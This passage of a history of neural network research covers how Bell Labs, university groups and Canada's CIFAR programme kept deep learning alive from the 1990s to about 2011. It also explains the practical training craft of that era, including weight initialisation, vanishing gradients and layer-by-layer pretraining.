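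LeCun, newly promoted to head of department, felt more or less forbidden to work on his own invention. Neural networks were losing favour anyway, and he stopped working on machine learning. He and a colleague, Léon Bottou, developed DjVu, a way of compressing scanned documents for the web. They also wrote up the group's work from the early 1990s. A long 1998 paper described a network with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights and constants, so at least part of the group's knowledge was put in writing while they were working on something else.

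Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019) describes all three men as having remained dedicated to neural networks through the mid-1990s and early 2000s. By LeCun's own account, however, he kept believing in them but did not work on them for about six years.

The cheque reader showed sceptics that neural networks could do a useful job, and it is sometimes cited as proof that the technology never really went away. But it did little to preserve the skill of building neural networks. The machines kept reading cheques for years after the company that sold them had lost touch with the people who understood them.

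AT&T's research laboratory shrank soon afterwards. The company cut research and development spending from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, and in January 2002 it dismissed about 200 scientists, nearly half of the core research staff, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). By 2004 its AI and machine learning groups were gone or nearly gone.

Michael Kearns ran one of those groups, separate from LeCun's, from 1997 to 2001. It had about 15 people and cost more than $2 million a year. In a 2005 e-mail to the newspaper's reporter, Kearns called it perhaps the strongest AI and machine learning group in the world, though he was judging his own group. He said universities had nothing like it because a department that had hired one AI professor was unlikely to hire another the next year, whereas Bell Labs would keep hiring in an area it had decided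 to focus on. The company could also close the whole group at once. Kearns thought AI in general was thriving by 2005, with its talent now spread across universities.

NEC kept much of LeCun's AT&T team together by hiring its members at the right time. LeCun's *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research* has a photograph of nine members taken just before most of them left in early 2002. Four of the nine, Bottou, Hans-Peter Graf, Eric Cosatto and Vladimir Vapnik, were working at NEC's laboratory in Princeton in 2006. LeCun also joined NEC, in February 2002, but did not stay long.

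Vapnik was the main inventor of the support vector machine, which he developed at Bell Labs with Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon, two other members of the same group. Boser had also designed the ANNA chip. Support vector machines and neural networks competed in the journals, but the researchers behind them had worked on the same corridor and used the same test data, and some kept working together after AT&T let them go.

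LeCun started working on convolutional networks again in 2002, hoping that NCR would not notice it owned the patents. NCR did not notice, and the patents expired in 2007. He also had his own software, a programming language called Lush. It had grown out of SN, a neural network program that he and Bottou began writing at the end of LeCun's doctorate. In September 2003, LeCun became a professor at New York University. He could now take doctoral students and choose his own subject, which no company had let him do since 1996.

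### The university groups

Hinton moved between four institutions in ten years before settling at the University of Toronto in 1987. He left Carnegie Mellon partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. LeCun spent a year with him in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher before going to Bell Labs.

According to Cardon and colleagues, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was the only source of support for Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in the lean years. That cannot be right for the whole period, because CIFAR did not start its neural network programme, NCAP, until 2004, and AT&T had been paying LeCun. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton credited Canadian public money from both CIFAR and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council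 (NSERC), the country's ordinary funder of university science, for the years from 1987 to 2017. Accounts of the period tend to omit NSERC, which is less glamorous than CIFAR.

In 1998 Hinton went to University College London to set up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, funded by a charitable foundation of the Sainsbury supermarket family. As in the 1970s, a sponsor interested in the brain was paying for work on neural networks while most computer scientists preferred other methods. Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001.

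Bengio came into the field through the same small circle. While LeCun was working in Toronto, he gave a talk at McGill University in Montreal and noticed Bengio, a master's student who asked unusually good questions. He later hired him at Bell Labs. Bengio became a professor at the University of Montreal in 1993 but kept working with the Bell Labs group. In the second half of the 1990s he began using neural networks to model language, and in 2003 he and three colleagues published a network that learned to predict the next word in a text.

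Bengio's students did not have his job security. In the podcast interview that Deep Dojo quotes, he said that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks. They feared that reviewers would reject their papers because of the subject, and reviewers quite often did. Haigh found the same pattern across AI as a whole, with established professors staying while opportunities for younger people shrank. Tenured professors can preserve a skill for as long as they keep working, but their tenure does not ensure that younger researchers will take over from them.

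A separate line of work began in Munich with a 1991 thesis at the Technical University by Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber. It analysed why networks that process sequences lose information from early in the sequence. The error signal usually shrinks towards zero as backpropagation carries it back through many steps. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with cells that can hold a value and pass an error back over hundreds of steps. Germany's national research foundation supported the work with a grant.

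By then Schmidhuber was in Lugano, Switzerland, at IDSIA, a small AI institute that an Italian businessman's foundation had set up in 1988. The group there kept working on LSTM. Felix Gers, a doctoral student, and his colleagues soon added a mechanism that lets a cell clear its memory, which became a standard part of the design. Hochreiter later did much of his work in bioinformatics. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all worked with or for one another, but the group in Munich and Lugano had developed largely outside their circle, so the survival of neural networks did not depend entirely on those three.

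### How many people were left

Cardon and colleagues measured the influence of neural networks and symbolic AI by counting the publications cited in papers on each. By this measure, neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, the same period in which neural network researchers remember becoming outcasts.

Part of the explanation is how they counted. They ran their search in 2018, so papers from the boom of the 2010s made work from the 1990s look more important. Their search terms also caught any engineer or scientist who had used an "artificial neural network" as a tool. There may have been thousands of these people, most of them probably training small networks, which was not hard by then.

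Few laboratories seem to have known how to make large networks with many layers work. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that "there were five laboratories in the world that knew how", and that his own had tried and failed. He was recalling events from long before, so the number is probably approximate, but Haigh names a similar number, four groups led by Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber that kept developing new kinds of network. If five laboratories each had as many people as LeCun's department in 2002, the total would be about 45. This is only a rough guess, because not everyone in his department worked on neural networks, and people came and went.

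The number of new doctorates would be a better measure of whether a new generation was learning the skill, but nobody seems to have counted them for these years. Bengio's trouble with his own students suggests that the number was low.

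## The Canadian programme and the other backers, 2004 to 2011

By the end of 2003 Hinton was in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York. All three had university posts and could take doctoral students, but reviewers were still rejecting papers because they used neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started NCAP, a programme that paid for these groups and some of their allies to meet regularly. Hinton's own list of grants suggests that NCAP did less to keep the subject alive than journalists often say, because it started late, cost little and was never his only source of money.

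### How the programme began

CIFAR's fellows keep their university posts and meet to share ideas across disciplines. Fraser Mustard, the doctor who founded the institute in 1982, wanted a "university without walls", according to The Economist's *The founding of Maple Valley* (2017). Hinton was a fellow from 1987 until he left for London in 1998. He told Do (2025), in CIFAR's *Reach 2025*, that the offer of the fellowship was part of the reason he had moved to Canada.

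After Hinton returned to Toronto, he organised a CIFAR workshop on the future of machine learning in July 2002, and the next year CIFAR gave him $10,000 to develop a proposal for a new programme (Hinton, 2015, *Curriculum Vitae*).

In December 2003 he ran another CIFAR workshop, in Vancouver. That was probably where about 15 researchers, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, made their case to Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programmes to back. Silverman had trained as a physician and had no stake in disputes among computer scientists. A panel of computer scientists might well have turned the group down, given how the field was treating neural network papers at the time.

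Hinton's partners in the proposal included Bengio and David Fleet, a computer vision researcher (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). They promised to study how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, then use the results to build machines that learn in a similar way. Like the Office of Naval Research and the Gatsby foundation before it, the programme's sponsor backed neural networks at least partly out of interest in the brain.

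LeCun joined from New York. Other early members from abroad included Andrew Ng, Max Welling and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. The Canadian members included Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. Zemel and Frey had done their doctorates with Hinton in the 1990s, so some of NCAP's members already knew one another.

### What the money paid for

CIFAR gave the programme $2.5 million for its first five years and another $2.5 million for the next five. Hinton does not name the currency, but it is almost certainly Canadian dollars, since CIFAR is a Canadian institute. CIFAR's web page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, dates the renewal to 2008, while Hinton lists the money under 2009. CIFAR presumably decided in one year and started paying in the next.

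The press has also reported a figure of about $10 million over ten years. Exchange rates can't explain the difference, because $5 million Canadian was worth about the same in American dollars, or somewhat less, for most of that decade. The higher figure might include CIFAR's own costs or payments that Hinton didn't handle, but without a published breakdown, $5 million is the better-supported total.

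Half a million dollars a year was too little to run many laboratories. Split equally among 15 members, it would have given each about $33,000, perhaps enough to support one graduate student. But it was enough to pay for meetings, and Hinton's list of the events he organised includes 16 CIFAR workshops and seven summer schools from 2004 to 2011. Most of the workshops were about vision or the brain, including visual attention, inhibitory nerve cells and the perception of human motion. By May 2011 there had also been one on using graphics chips for machine learning.

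From 2004 to 2010, CIFAR held a workshop in Vancouver every December, when the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) met there. When the conference moved to Spain in 2011, the workshop moved too. This timing helped to keep costs down, because many members would have been travelling to the conference anyway, and CIFAR could bring them together for the price of a few extra hotel nights.

### The summer school

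The first NCAP summer school, modelled on the connectionist summer schools of the 1980s, took place in Toronto in July 2005. It lasted five days and had 28 participants, whom CIFAR selected by competition. Most of the students came from the groups of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, then starting a doctorate with Hinton, described the school as "Geoff Hinton's buddies coming together" (Hemmadi 2024, *'Future leaders'*). *Rogue to vogue* (Hemmadi 2023) puts the early classes at about 15 people, so attendance may have varied from year to year, or people may be remembering different things.

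Professors gave tutorials in the mornings and students presented their own work. On some afternoons the participants coded together, building and testing models.

CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), the programme for the school's third year, lists five tutors and 21 shorter talks, so a large share of the attendees must have spoken. Hinton and Bengio taught deep networks, and the other three tutors lectured on human and animal vision. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, spoke on modelling sequences. Dumitru Erhan compared deep networks on problems where many things vary at once, and Raia Hadsell described robots that learned to drive off-road.

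The school gave students help that they could not get from a paper. Graham Taylor, one of Hinton's doctoral students, once watched someone from Bengio's laboratory demonstrate a solution to a technical problem that Taylor had been working on for months, which saved him from spending more months on it. Taylor remembered a friendly rivalry between Toronto and Montreal.

The students also helped one another with their careers. When Taylor got his first faculty job, Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's who had become a professor a year earlier, sent Taylor a copy of his own successful application for a federal grant. The application was explicit knowledge, but a newcomer usually has to know somebody well before asking for a copy.

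### The 2007 satellite meeting

NIPS ended each year with two days of workshops at Whistler, a ski resort north of Vancouver. A 2007 meeting on deep learning, the name then coming into use for training networks with many layers, was not one of the regular workshops. It took place in Vancouver on the afternoon of Thursday 6 December, just before people left for Whistler.

NIPS advertised it on the conference website as a "satellite meeting" from 2:00 to 5:30. Admission was free but required separate registration. A free bus left for Whistler afterwards so that attendees could still get to the workshops.

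There is little evidence for the usual story that the conference rejected the group's proposal. According to *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, a post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. The only reply came from a reader who asked why the organisers had turned down the deep learning proposal, and nobody answered there. Both accounts could be true, since organisers with too many proposals have to reject some, and they may have been readier to reject one on neural networks.

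The group still had a place at NIPS, where Hinton taught a two-hour tutorial that same year. By 2009 Whistler had an official workshop on deep learning for speech recognition, and Hinton gave one of the main conference's plenary lectures.

The organisers of the satellite meeting reported in their announcement that new learning methods were already beating the best previous systems in certain areas. But they also planned to discuss what deep learning was good for, how to define it formally and what makes one internal representation better than another. Researchers rarely get to raise such basic questions in a conference paper, especially when the reviewers doubt the whole approach.

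Larochelle got such a review for his first paper on deep learning. As he remembers it, the reviewer found the ideas interesting but rejected the paper because it used neural networks. An author can't learn from such a review whether the method works. At a summer school or workshop, the listeners had trained similar networks and could point out a mistake or say they had seen the same effect. Students could also see that professors in three cities thought the subject had a future, which must have mattered to anyone whose supervisor had had to persuade them to work on it.

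The drawback was that a small group that meets often can become too easy on its own ideas and harder for outsiders to join. In the early 2010s Kyunghyun Cho was working on neural networks in Finland and knew the group, which he called the "so-called Canadian mafia", only from its papers. He first attended the summer school in 2014, after moving to Bengio's laboratory.

### The other backers

Cardon and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, described CIFAR as the only support that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had in the lean years. For Hinton, at least, this is wrong even for the years when NCAP existed. He had these other grants between 2002 and 2011:

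| Source | Amount in dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Canada Research Chair | 1.4 million over seven years from 2002 | Chair in machine learning |
| NSERC, Canada's science research council | About 120,000 a year, rising to 200,000 in 2011 | General research |
| NSERC | 194,000 over two years from 2008 | Project shared with Zemel |
| Canada Foundation for Innovation and Ontario Innovation Trust | 487,714 from 2002 and 94,028 in 2009 | Computing equipment |
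| Canadian Institutes of Health Research | 1.5 million over five years from 2003 | Genomics project shared with five others |
| Merfin, an American company | 50,000 in 2007 | One postdoctoral researcher |
| Microsoft and Google | About 112,000 in gifts from 2007 to 2011 | General support, document search and speech |

The chair and the main NSERC grant together came to more than $300,000 a year in the middle of the decade, while CIFAR was paying about $500,000 a year for the entire network of researchers. Some of the chair money presumably went on Hinton's salary, and the genomics project had little to do with sustaining neural network research. Even so, Canada's ordinary science agencies were paying for most of the people and machines in his laboratory, and CIFAR was paying for the laboratory's researchers to meet others in the network.

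The funders demanded less of recipients than they might have. In *Canada, an Early A.I. Hub, Fights to Stay Relevant* (2024), Hinton said that neural networks took a long time to produce practical applications, so somebody had to fund people who had no spectacular uses to show. He said it was "much harder to get that money" in the United States.

LeCun, who worked there, seems to have found money for applications instead. Hadsell, the student who spoke about off-road robots in 2007, was in his group. CIFAR's anniversary timeline, *It's only impossible until it's not*, mentions that DARPA used LeCun's convolutional networks to detect large obstacles from a distance. American defence money therefore probably supported part of his research, though that research had to produce a robot.

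Schmidhuber's group in Lugano worked outside NCAP. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* describes LeCun, Bengio and Hinton as "three CIFAR-funded collaborators". He objected that their 2015 survey of deep learning cited one another's work heavily and failed to credit earlier inventors. He has his own reputation to defend, and who invented what is a separate question. But his group kept training neural networks through the same years without CIFAR's programme, so the programme cannot have been essential to everyone.

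### The gap between CIFAR's two AI programmes

CIFAR's support for AI began in 1983 with its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society. CIFAR's history of its programmes, CIFAR Programs Through the Years, describes a decade of contributions to computer vision and to knowledge representation, a branch of symbolic AI. It gives no closing date for the programme, but lists no other AI programme until NCAP.

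If the first programme did end around 1993, CIFAR had no AI programme for about eleven years. Hinton remained a CIFAR fellow until 1998, then had no fellowship there until 2004. Cardon and colleagues put the worst period for neural networks at 1995 to 2007, so NCAP existed for only the last four of those thirteen years.

Other backers supported the researchers during the gap. The Gatsby foundation committed £10 million to its London unit for the ten years from 1998. A pound bought more than two Canadian dollars for most of that time, so this was roughly four times what NCAP received in ten years, although the unit was a full research institute and Hinton stayed for only three years. AT&T and then NEC paid LeCun, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal.

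### Whether CIFAR saved the field

Many journalists have written that CIFAR saved neural network research. According to BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams*, for example, the institute attracted a small group of academics to Canada by funding neural networks when they were unfashionable. This is partly true of Hinton, who moved there in 1987. The article also places LeCun at the University of Toronto, but he spent only one year there, as a postdoctoral researcher, long before NCAP.

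The dates are the main problem for this view. By 2004 the worst of the winter was nearly over, and the people who later became famous were already working on neural networks again. LeCun had returned to convolutional networks in 2002, and Bengio had published his language model in 2003. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh wrote the 2006 paper that revived interest in deep networks by training them one layer at a time. Teh had finished his doctorate in 2003 and Osindero in 2004, and the paper built on a training method that Hinton had published in 2002. NCAP may have given these researchers time and encouragement, but it did not train them or start this line of work.

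The professors, at least, would probably have kept working on neural networks without CIFAR's support. Hinton had done so since the 1970s under much worse conditions, and all three had jobs that did not depend on CIFAR.

This is less clearly true of the students. Salakhutdinov was working at a Toronto bank in 2005 when he ran into Hinton on the street. Hinton took him to his office and showed him the mathematics of the new layer-by-layer method, and Salakhutdinov gave up banking for a doctorate. He was recruited through luck and Hinton's enthusiasm rather than through any programme, but his case shows how easily the field could lose or gain one of its few young researchers.

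Hinton's list of doctoral students suggests that NCAP didn't increase the number of researchers his group produced. Seventeen people completed doctorates with him from 1987 to 1997, and eleven from 2005 to the middle of 2015. Several theses from the 1990s and early 2000s were on other kinds of statistical model, or on proteins or animation, whereas most of the later ones were about deep networks. It seems that even Hinton's earlier students hadn't relied entirely on neural networks. The titles don't show whether later students concentrated on deep networks because of NCAP or because the networks had begun to work.

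CIFAR's most plausible effect was to speed up research by making several small groups work more like one larger one. In 2010 Hinton published papers with Larochelle, who had trained in Montreal, and with Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had trained under LeCun. Techniques could pass between the laboratories in days at a workshop, whereas a journal might have taken a year or refused the paper. Bengio, quoted in Deep Dojo, called deep learning a new wave "that CIFAR has promoted", which is a more modest claim than saying CIFAR rescued the field.

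An evaluation of CIFAR for a later period by Canada's industry department, ISED, supports the same conclusion. ISED found that the institute had helped improve coordination in research areas where the country was already strong, and had helped researchers win money from other sources. If NCAP had a similar effect, some of Hinton's other grants might have been smaller without it, and adding up the dollars would understate its importance.

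Nobody can say how much time NCAP saved. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had known one another since the 1980s and would have kept in touch without it. Faster chips and larger datasets were coming regardless of CIFAR. Without NCAP, a delay of a few years seems more likely than the loss of the whole approach, but this is a guess about what a few dozen people would have done.

### Survivorship bias

People study this group because it turned out to be right, which invites survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted or succeeded. Other small groups have surely spent decades on unpopular ideas that never worked, with equally loyal students and patient funders, but hardly anyone collects their recollections of the hard years. The history of neural networks can therefore show how a small group kept a skill going, but not how often this kind of loyalty leads to success.

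CIFAR's record gives some sense of what is missing. The institute lists 19 programmes that it started between 1983 and 2007. One of them, Nanoelectronics, began in 1999 to look for technologies that could overcome the limits of silicon chips. Its members worked for fifteen years and made several advances, including control over three interacting electrons, but the chips that train today's neural networks are still made of silicon. Nanoelectronics was the same sort of patient, high-risk investment as NCAP, yet few people outside physics have heard of it.

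A funder with 19 programmes has a fair chance of one great success without any special foresight. If each had a 5% chance of transforming its field, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. The 5% is invented, and CIFAR may well have chosen better than that, but the success of NCAP alone cannot show whether it did.

CIFAR also has an interest in how people tell the story, because it depends on governments and donors. In 2017 the Canadian government asked it to lead a $125 million national AI strategy. CIFAR's *Our Story* lists "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence" among its achievements. Its histories also place Hinton in the first group of researchers in the 1983 programme, although he was then at Carnegie Mellon and did not join until 1987. This minor mistake makes CIFAR's backing look four years longer than it was.

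Hinton has a different interest in the story, which he uses to urge politicians to fund basic research whose results may take decades. He has been careful to thank NSERC as well as CIFAR. He advises young scientists to look for something they think everyone else is doing wrong, and not to give up on it "until you understand why you are wrong". That worked for him, but a researcher who followed the same advice with a bad idea could easily have spent a whole career on it, and would not be interviewed about persistence today.

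## What the survivors knew about training networks

A computer vision researcher whose own laboratory had tried and failed to make neural networks work told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world could do it. Backpropagation had been in print since the mid-1980s, so those five must have known something more. Most of that knowledge seems to have been numerical choices that kept a usable signal moving through many layers, along with practice in diagnosing networks that would not learn.

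He also remembered that LeCun, then a guest professor, would say he had a ten-layer network, and his hosts would object that it worked no better than the last one. LeCun would then blame the shortage of data. Some of the failures outside the five laboratories may therefore have had little to do with skill.

### Vanishing gradients

Backpropagation starts at the last layer and works backward, multiplying the error signal at each layer by the connection weights and by the slope of each unit's response. For the sigmoid unit described earlier, with k = 1, the slope is o(1 − o), where o is the unit's output. The slope is at most 0.25, when o is 0.5. Along a single chain of ten units joined by weights of 1, the signal therefore shrinks to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its original size. The early layers then receive almost no correction, so their weights stay close to their random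 starting values and the later layers receive inputs that training has barely changed.

Making the weights larger does not reliably solve the problem. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also push a unit towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope is much smaller. At an output of 0.95, it is below 0.05. If the weight times the slope stays above 1, the signal grows at every layer instead of shrinking. At 1.5 per layer, it is about 58 times larger after ten layers. In a real network, the error reaches each unit by many paths, which may reinforce or cancel one another, so the figure of one millionth is only an illustration.

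Hochreiter's 1991 thesis analysed this problem, and Schmidhuber wrote in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that it motivated all of his group's later deep learning research in the 1990s and 2000s. Bengio and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994, so at least two of the surviving groups understood the problem well before the revival.

A researcher who had not read this work would have found that a network with five layers did worse than one with two, and would naturally have concluded that extra layers were useless. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) gave this first impression as one reason why hardly anybody had published on large, deep, plain networks.

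### Starting weights

The signal going forward through the network can also fade, at a rate that depends on the starting weights. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight, and the inputs and weights are independent and average zero. The standard deviation of the sum is then √n times the standard deviation of the weights times that of the inputs.

Suppose each unit has 1,000 inputs and passes on their weighted sum. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, each layer multiplies the signal's size by √1000 × 0.01, or 0.316, and after eight layers one ten-thousandth of the signal is left. If the standard deviation is 1/√1000, about 0.032, the factor is exactly 1 and the signal keeps its size through any number of layers. The two settings differ by a factor of about three, which looks harmless if you consider only one layer.

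*Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) recommended drawing a unit's initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, and using a matching response function, 1.7159 tanh(2x/3). Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When the function's input has a standard deviation of about 1, so does its output, and the next layer starts from the same conditions. Its outputs also centre on zero, whereas those of an ordinary sigmoid are always positive.

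Twelve years later, *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) examined a slightly different common practice, drawing each weight uniformly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. Weights drawn this way have a standard deviation of only 1/√(3n), so each layer shrinks the signal to 0.58 of its size even before the units' curves reduce it further.

To preserve the signal on the way forward, the weights must have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of units in the layer before. To preserve the error on the way back, they must have a variance of 1/n₂, where n₂ is the number of units in the layer after. Glorot and Bengio compromised on 2/(n₁ + n₂). They tested this rule on networks with five hidden layers (those between the input and the output) of 1,000 units each. One task was to name the shapes in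 artificial images containing one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks got wrong.

| Units and starting weights | Artificial shapes | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs | Small grey photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.90 | 70.58 |
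| Tanh, new weights | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |

The new weights cut the error of the tanh networks on the shapes by more than two-fifths, but the gains on photographs were only two or three percentage points. The sigmoid networks did little better on the shapes than random guessing among the nine possible answers. Glorot and Bengio found that, during training, the last hidden layer quickly settled near zero, where a sigmoid's slope almost disappears. A network with four hidden layers eventually escaped this state, but one with five never did.

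A laboratory that used sigmoid units and the usual initial weights could therefore have run correct code for weeks and wrongly concluded that deep networks do not work.

### Inputs, learning rates, batches and stopping

Researchers also had to prepare the data. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so every input is zero or positive. Each training example therefore pushes all the weights leading into a first-layer unit in the same direction, up or down. If some need to rise and others to fall, training zigzags towards the answer. Centring the inputs on zero avoids this. Cireşan and colleagues, for example, divided each brightness value by 127.5 and subtracted 1 to get a range from −1 to 1.

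In *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, Bengio (2012) described the learning rate as often the most important setting. He suggested 0.01 as a first guess for a standard network but thought it foolish to rely on that alone. It is safer to begin with a high rate and divide it by three each time the error grows out of control. The best rate is usually within a factor of two of the highest stable rate.

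*A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Hinton, 2010) gives another check, which is to compare the size of each weight change with the size of the weight. The change should be about a thousandth as large, give or take a factor of ten. The only source Hinton cited for this rule was a personal communication in 2002 from Max Welling, who was later an early member of the Canadian programme.

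The programmer also has to choose how many examples the program examines before changing the weights. Averaging over the whole training set gives the most accurate slope, but with 60,000 images it allows only one change per pass through the data, while batches of ten allow 6,000. The slopes from small batches are noisy, but the best direction shifts as soon as the weights move, so calculating it precisely has little benefit. Hinton recommended batches of about ten for most datasets and Bengio suggested 32, with the examples in random order. Hinton called very large batches "a serious mistake", because a batch ten times as large does not permit steps ten times as long.

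A network that trains for too long starts to memorise its examples. In early stopping, the researcher keeps some examples out of training, measures the error on them at intervals, and uses the weights from the point where that error was lowest. The error fluctuates, so the program has to continue for a while after each apparent minimum. Bengio liked early stopping because it determines how long to train with almost no extra computation. But he warned that it can hide the effects of other bad settings, and advised turning it off when studying those settings one at a time.

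Bengio counted ten or more settings in many deep learning methods. Trying every combination of three values for each of ten settings would take 59,049 runs, or nearly seven years at an hour per run. An experienced researcher who knew which two or three settings to try first could get a working network in days. Knowing this was probably the main practical advantage of having trained as a researcher in one of the five laboratories, and the advantage would have been greatest when computers were slow.

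### How researchers wrote the craft down

In 1996 Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller organised a NIPS workshop called Tricks of the Trade. LeCun and Bottou's contribution, *The BackPropagation CookBook*, became *Efficient Backprop*. *Efficient Backprop* offers tricks that are, in the words of its abstract, "rarely exposed in serious technical publications".

Orr and Müller turned the workshop into a book in 1998. In its introduction (republished as Müller 2012, *Introduction*), they wrote that most tricks were "hidden in people's heads" or in the back pages of conference papers, and that newcomers wasted much time wondering why their networks trained so slowly and performed so poorly.

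The 17 chapters of the 1998 book included one on handwriting recognition for Apple's Newton handheld computer and others on economic forecasting. Many more than five groups could therefore train useful networks in the late 1990s. The vision researcher's figure of five makes sense only for large networks with many layers, or perhaps only for those used on images.

The book appeared when neural networks were losing favour and LeCun had already left the subject to work on document compression. It was a good time to record the tricks, because the people who knew them still remembered them. But the field was losing students, so there were few readers for a practical manual.

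Hinton wrote his 2010 guide for a different purpose, to help other researchers use a kind of network with which the Toronto group had several years of recent experience. He pointed out that the code for an experiment records every decision, but not the reasons for the decisions or the effect of small changes. He added that a novice with a new problem also has to be able to work out which decision made the training fail, so his guide explains how to read the symptoms. For example, he advised readers to watch a convenient measure of error called the reconstruction error, but not to trust it, because it can fall while the network is getting worse.

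Besides Welling's rule, he acknowledged advice from Vinod Nair in 2007 on splitting batches between processors, and from Tijmen Tieleman in 2008 on when to use probabilities instead of random values. People in Toronto had been telling one another these details for years.

The book's second edition, *Neural Networks* (edited by Montavon, Orr and Müller, 2012), added 13 chapters, including Hinton's guide and Bengio's recommendations. Bengio warned that researchers had often not formally tested the advice and that different groups sometimes disagreed on it.

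The guides did not end the need for personal contact. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Ilya Sutskever, by then at Google, spoke of a strong "oral tradition" in training deep networks. It recommends an apprenticeship with experienced users as the best way to learn, though newcomers prepared for a lot of trial and error could manage without one. It also mentions early programs that chose settings automatically and did at least as well as human experts. A laboratory with enough computing power could therefore replace at least part of the oral tradition with automated search.

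### Knowledge in software

LeCun and Bottou's language Lush, which grew out of their earlier program SN, preserved some of the craft in a form people could use without fully understanding it. Writing backpropagation by hand for each new network means working out every derivative, and Bengio described the resulting code as verbose and brittle. In Lush, and in the later library Torch, each operation came as a ready-made component with one procedure to calculate its output from its inputs and another to pass the error back. A researcher could join components in a new arrangement and get the right derivatives automatically.

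Theano, a library from Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, went further. It worked out formulas for the slopes as a mathematician would, then rearranged them to run faster and to avoid numerical problems that users previously had to know about. For instance, it could work with the logarithms of probabilities, because very small probabilities can round to zero in a computer.

Programming graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw images, required skills that nobody could have preserved from the 1980s. Until the chip maker NVIDIA released its CUDA programming language in 2007, anyone training a network on a GPU had to express the calculation as drawing operations. A few groups had managed this by 2005, with modest gains in speed.

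Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, later wrote GPU code that split the training of AlexNet, the network that won an important image recognition contest in 2012, across several chips. The vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues called this "totally incredible geek knowledge" and thought the network would not have worked without it. AlexNet depended on new programming skill at least as much as on the expertise Hinton had preserved.

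### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Layer-by-layer pretraining, the technique that revived interest in deep networks in 2006, was a way around the vanishing error signal. It is different from the large-scale pretraining of today's language models. The program trains the first layer alone to capture patterns in the data, without using the correct answers. It then trains the second layer on the first layer's outputs, and so on up the network. Finally, it adds an output layer and adjusts the whole network by backpropagation. The error signal still fades on its way down, but the early layers already capture useful patterns.

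Hinton, Osindero and Teh built each layer from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified relative of the 1985 Boltzmann machine. It has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units, with connections only between the two groups. The program shows it an image v and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted inputs. It then runs the connections in reverse to produce a reconstruction of the image, and calculates the hidden units again. Each weight changes by

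Δw = ε(⟨vh⟩ for the data − ⟨vh⟩ for the reconstruction),

where ε is the learning rate and ⟨vh⟩ measures how often the visible and hidden units at the two ends of the connection are on together. When the reconstructions match the data, the two terms are equal and the weights stop changing on average.

This rule only roughly approximates the mathematically correct one, and Hinton acknowledged a proof by Sutskever and Tieleman that it does not follow the slope of any function. This probably did not reassure reviewers who objected to ordinary neural networks because they were not convex. But the rule worked in many applications. Bengio's group and Ranzato, working with LeCun, soon had alternatives based on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input.

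The results seemed to justify the extra effort. According to slides from Hinton's course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, ordinary backpropagation had an error rate of 1.6% on the MNIST digits when the network had no information about how the pixels were arranged. By 2007 Salakhutdinov and colleagues had reached 1% with a pretrained network that also used no special knowledge of images.

Schmidhuber, working in Munich, had used a form of pretraining on a stack of sequence-processing networks before Hinton's group tried the idea. In *Deep Learning* (2020), he dates this to 1991, fifteen years before the Toronto paper.

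Pretraining became less important partly because researchers discovered why it helped. It gave the network a better starting point, but Glorot and Bengio found that well-scaled random weights removed much of its advantage. It also let the network learn from unlabelled examples when labelled ones were scarce, which mattered less for image recognition as labelled datasets grew. LeCun, quoted by Deep Dojo, said that large amounts of data, very large networks and very fast computers had "rendered moot" pretraining and several other techniques his group had invented.

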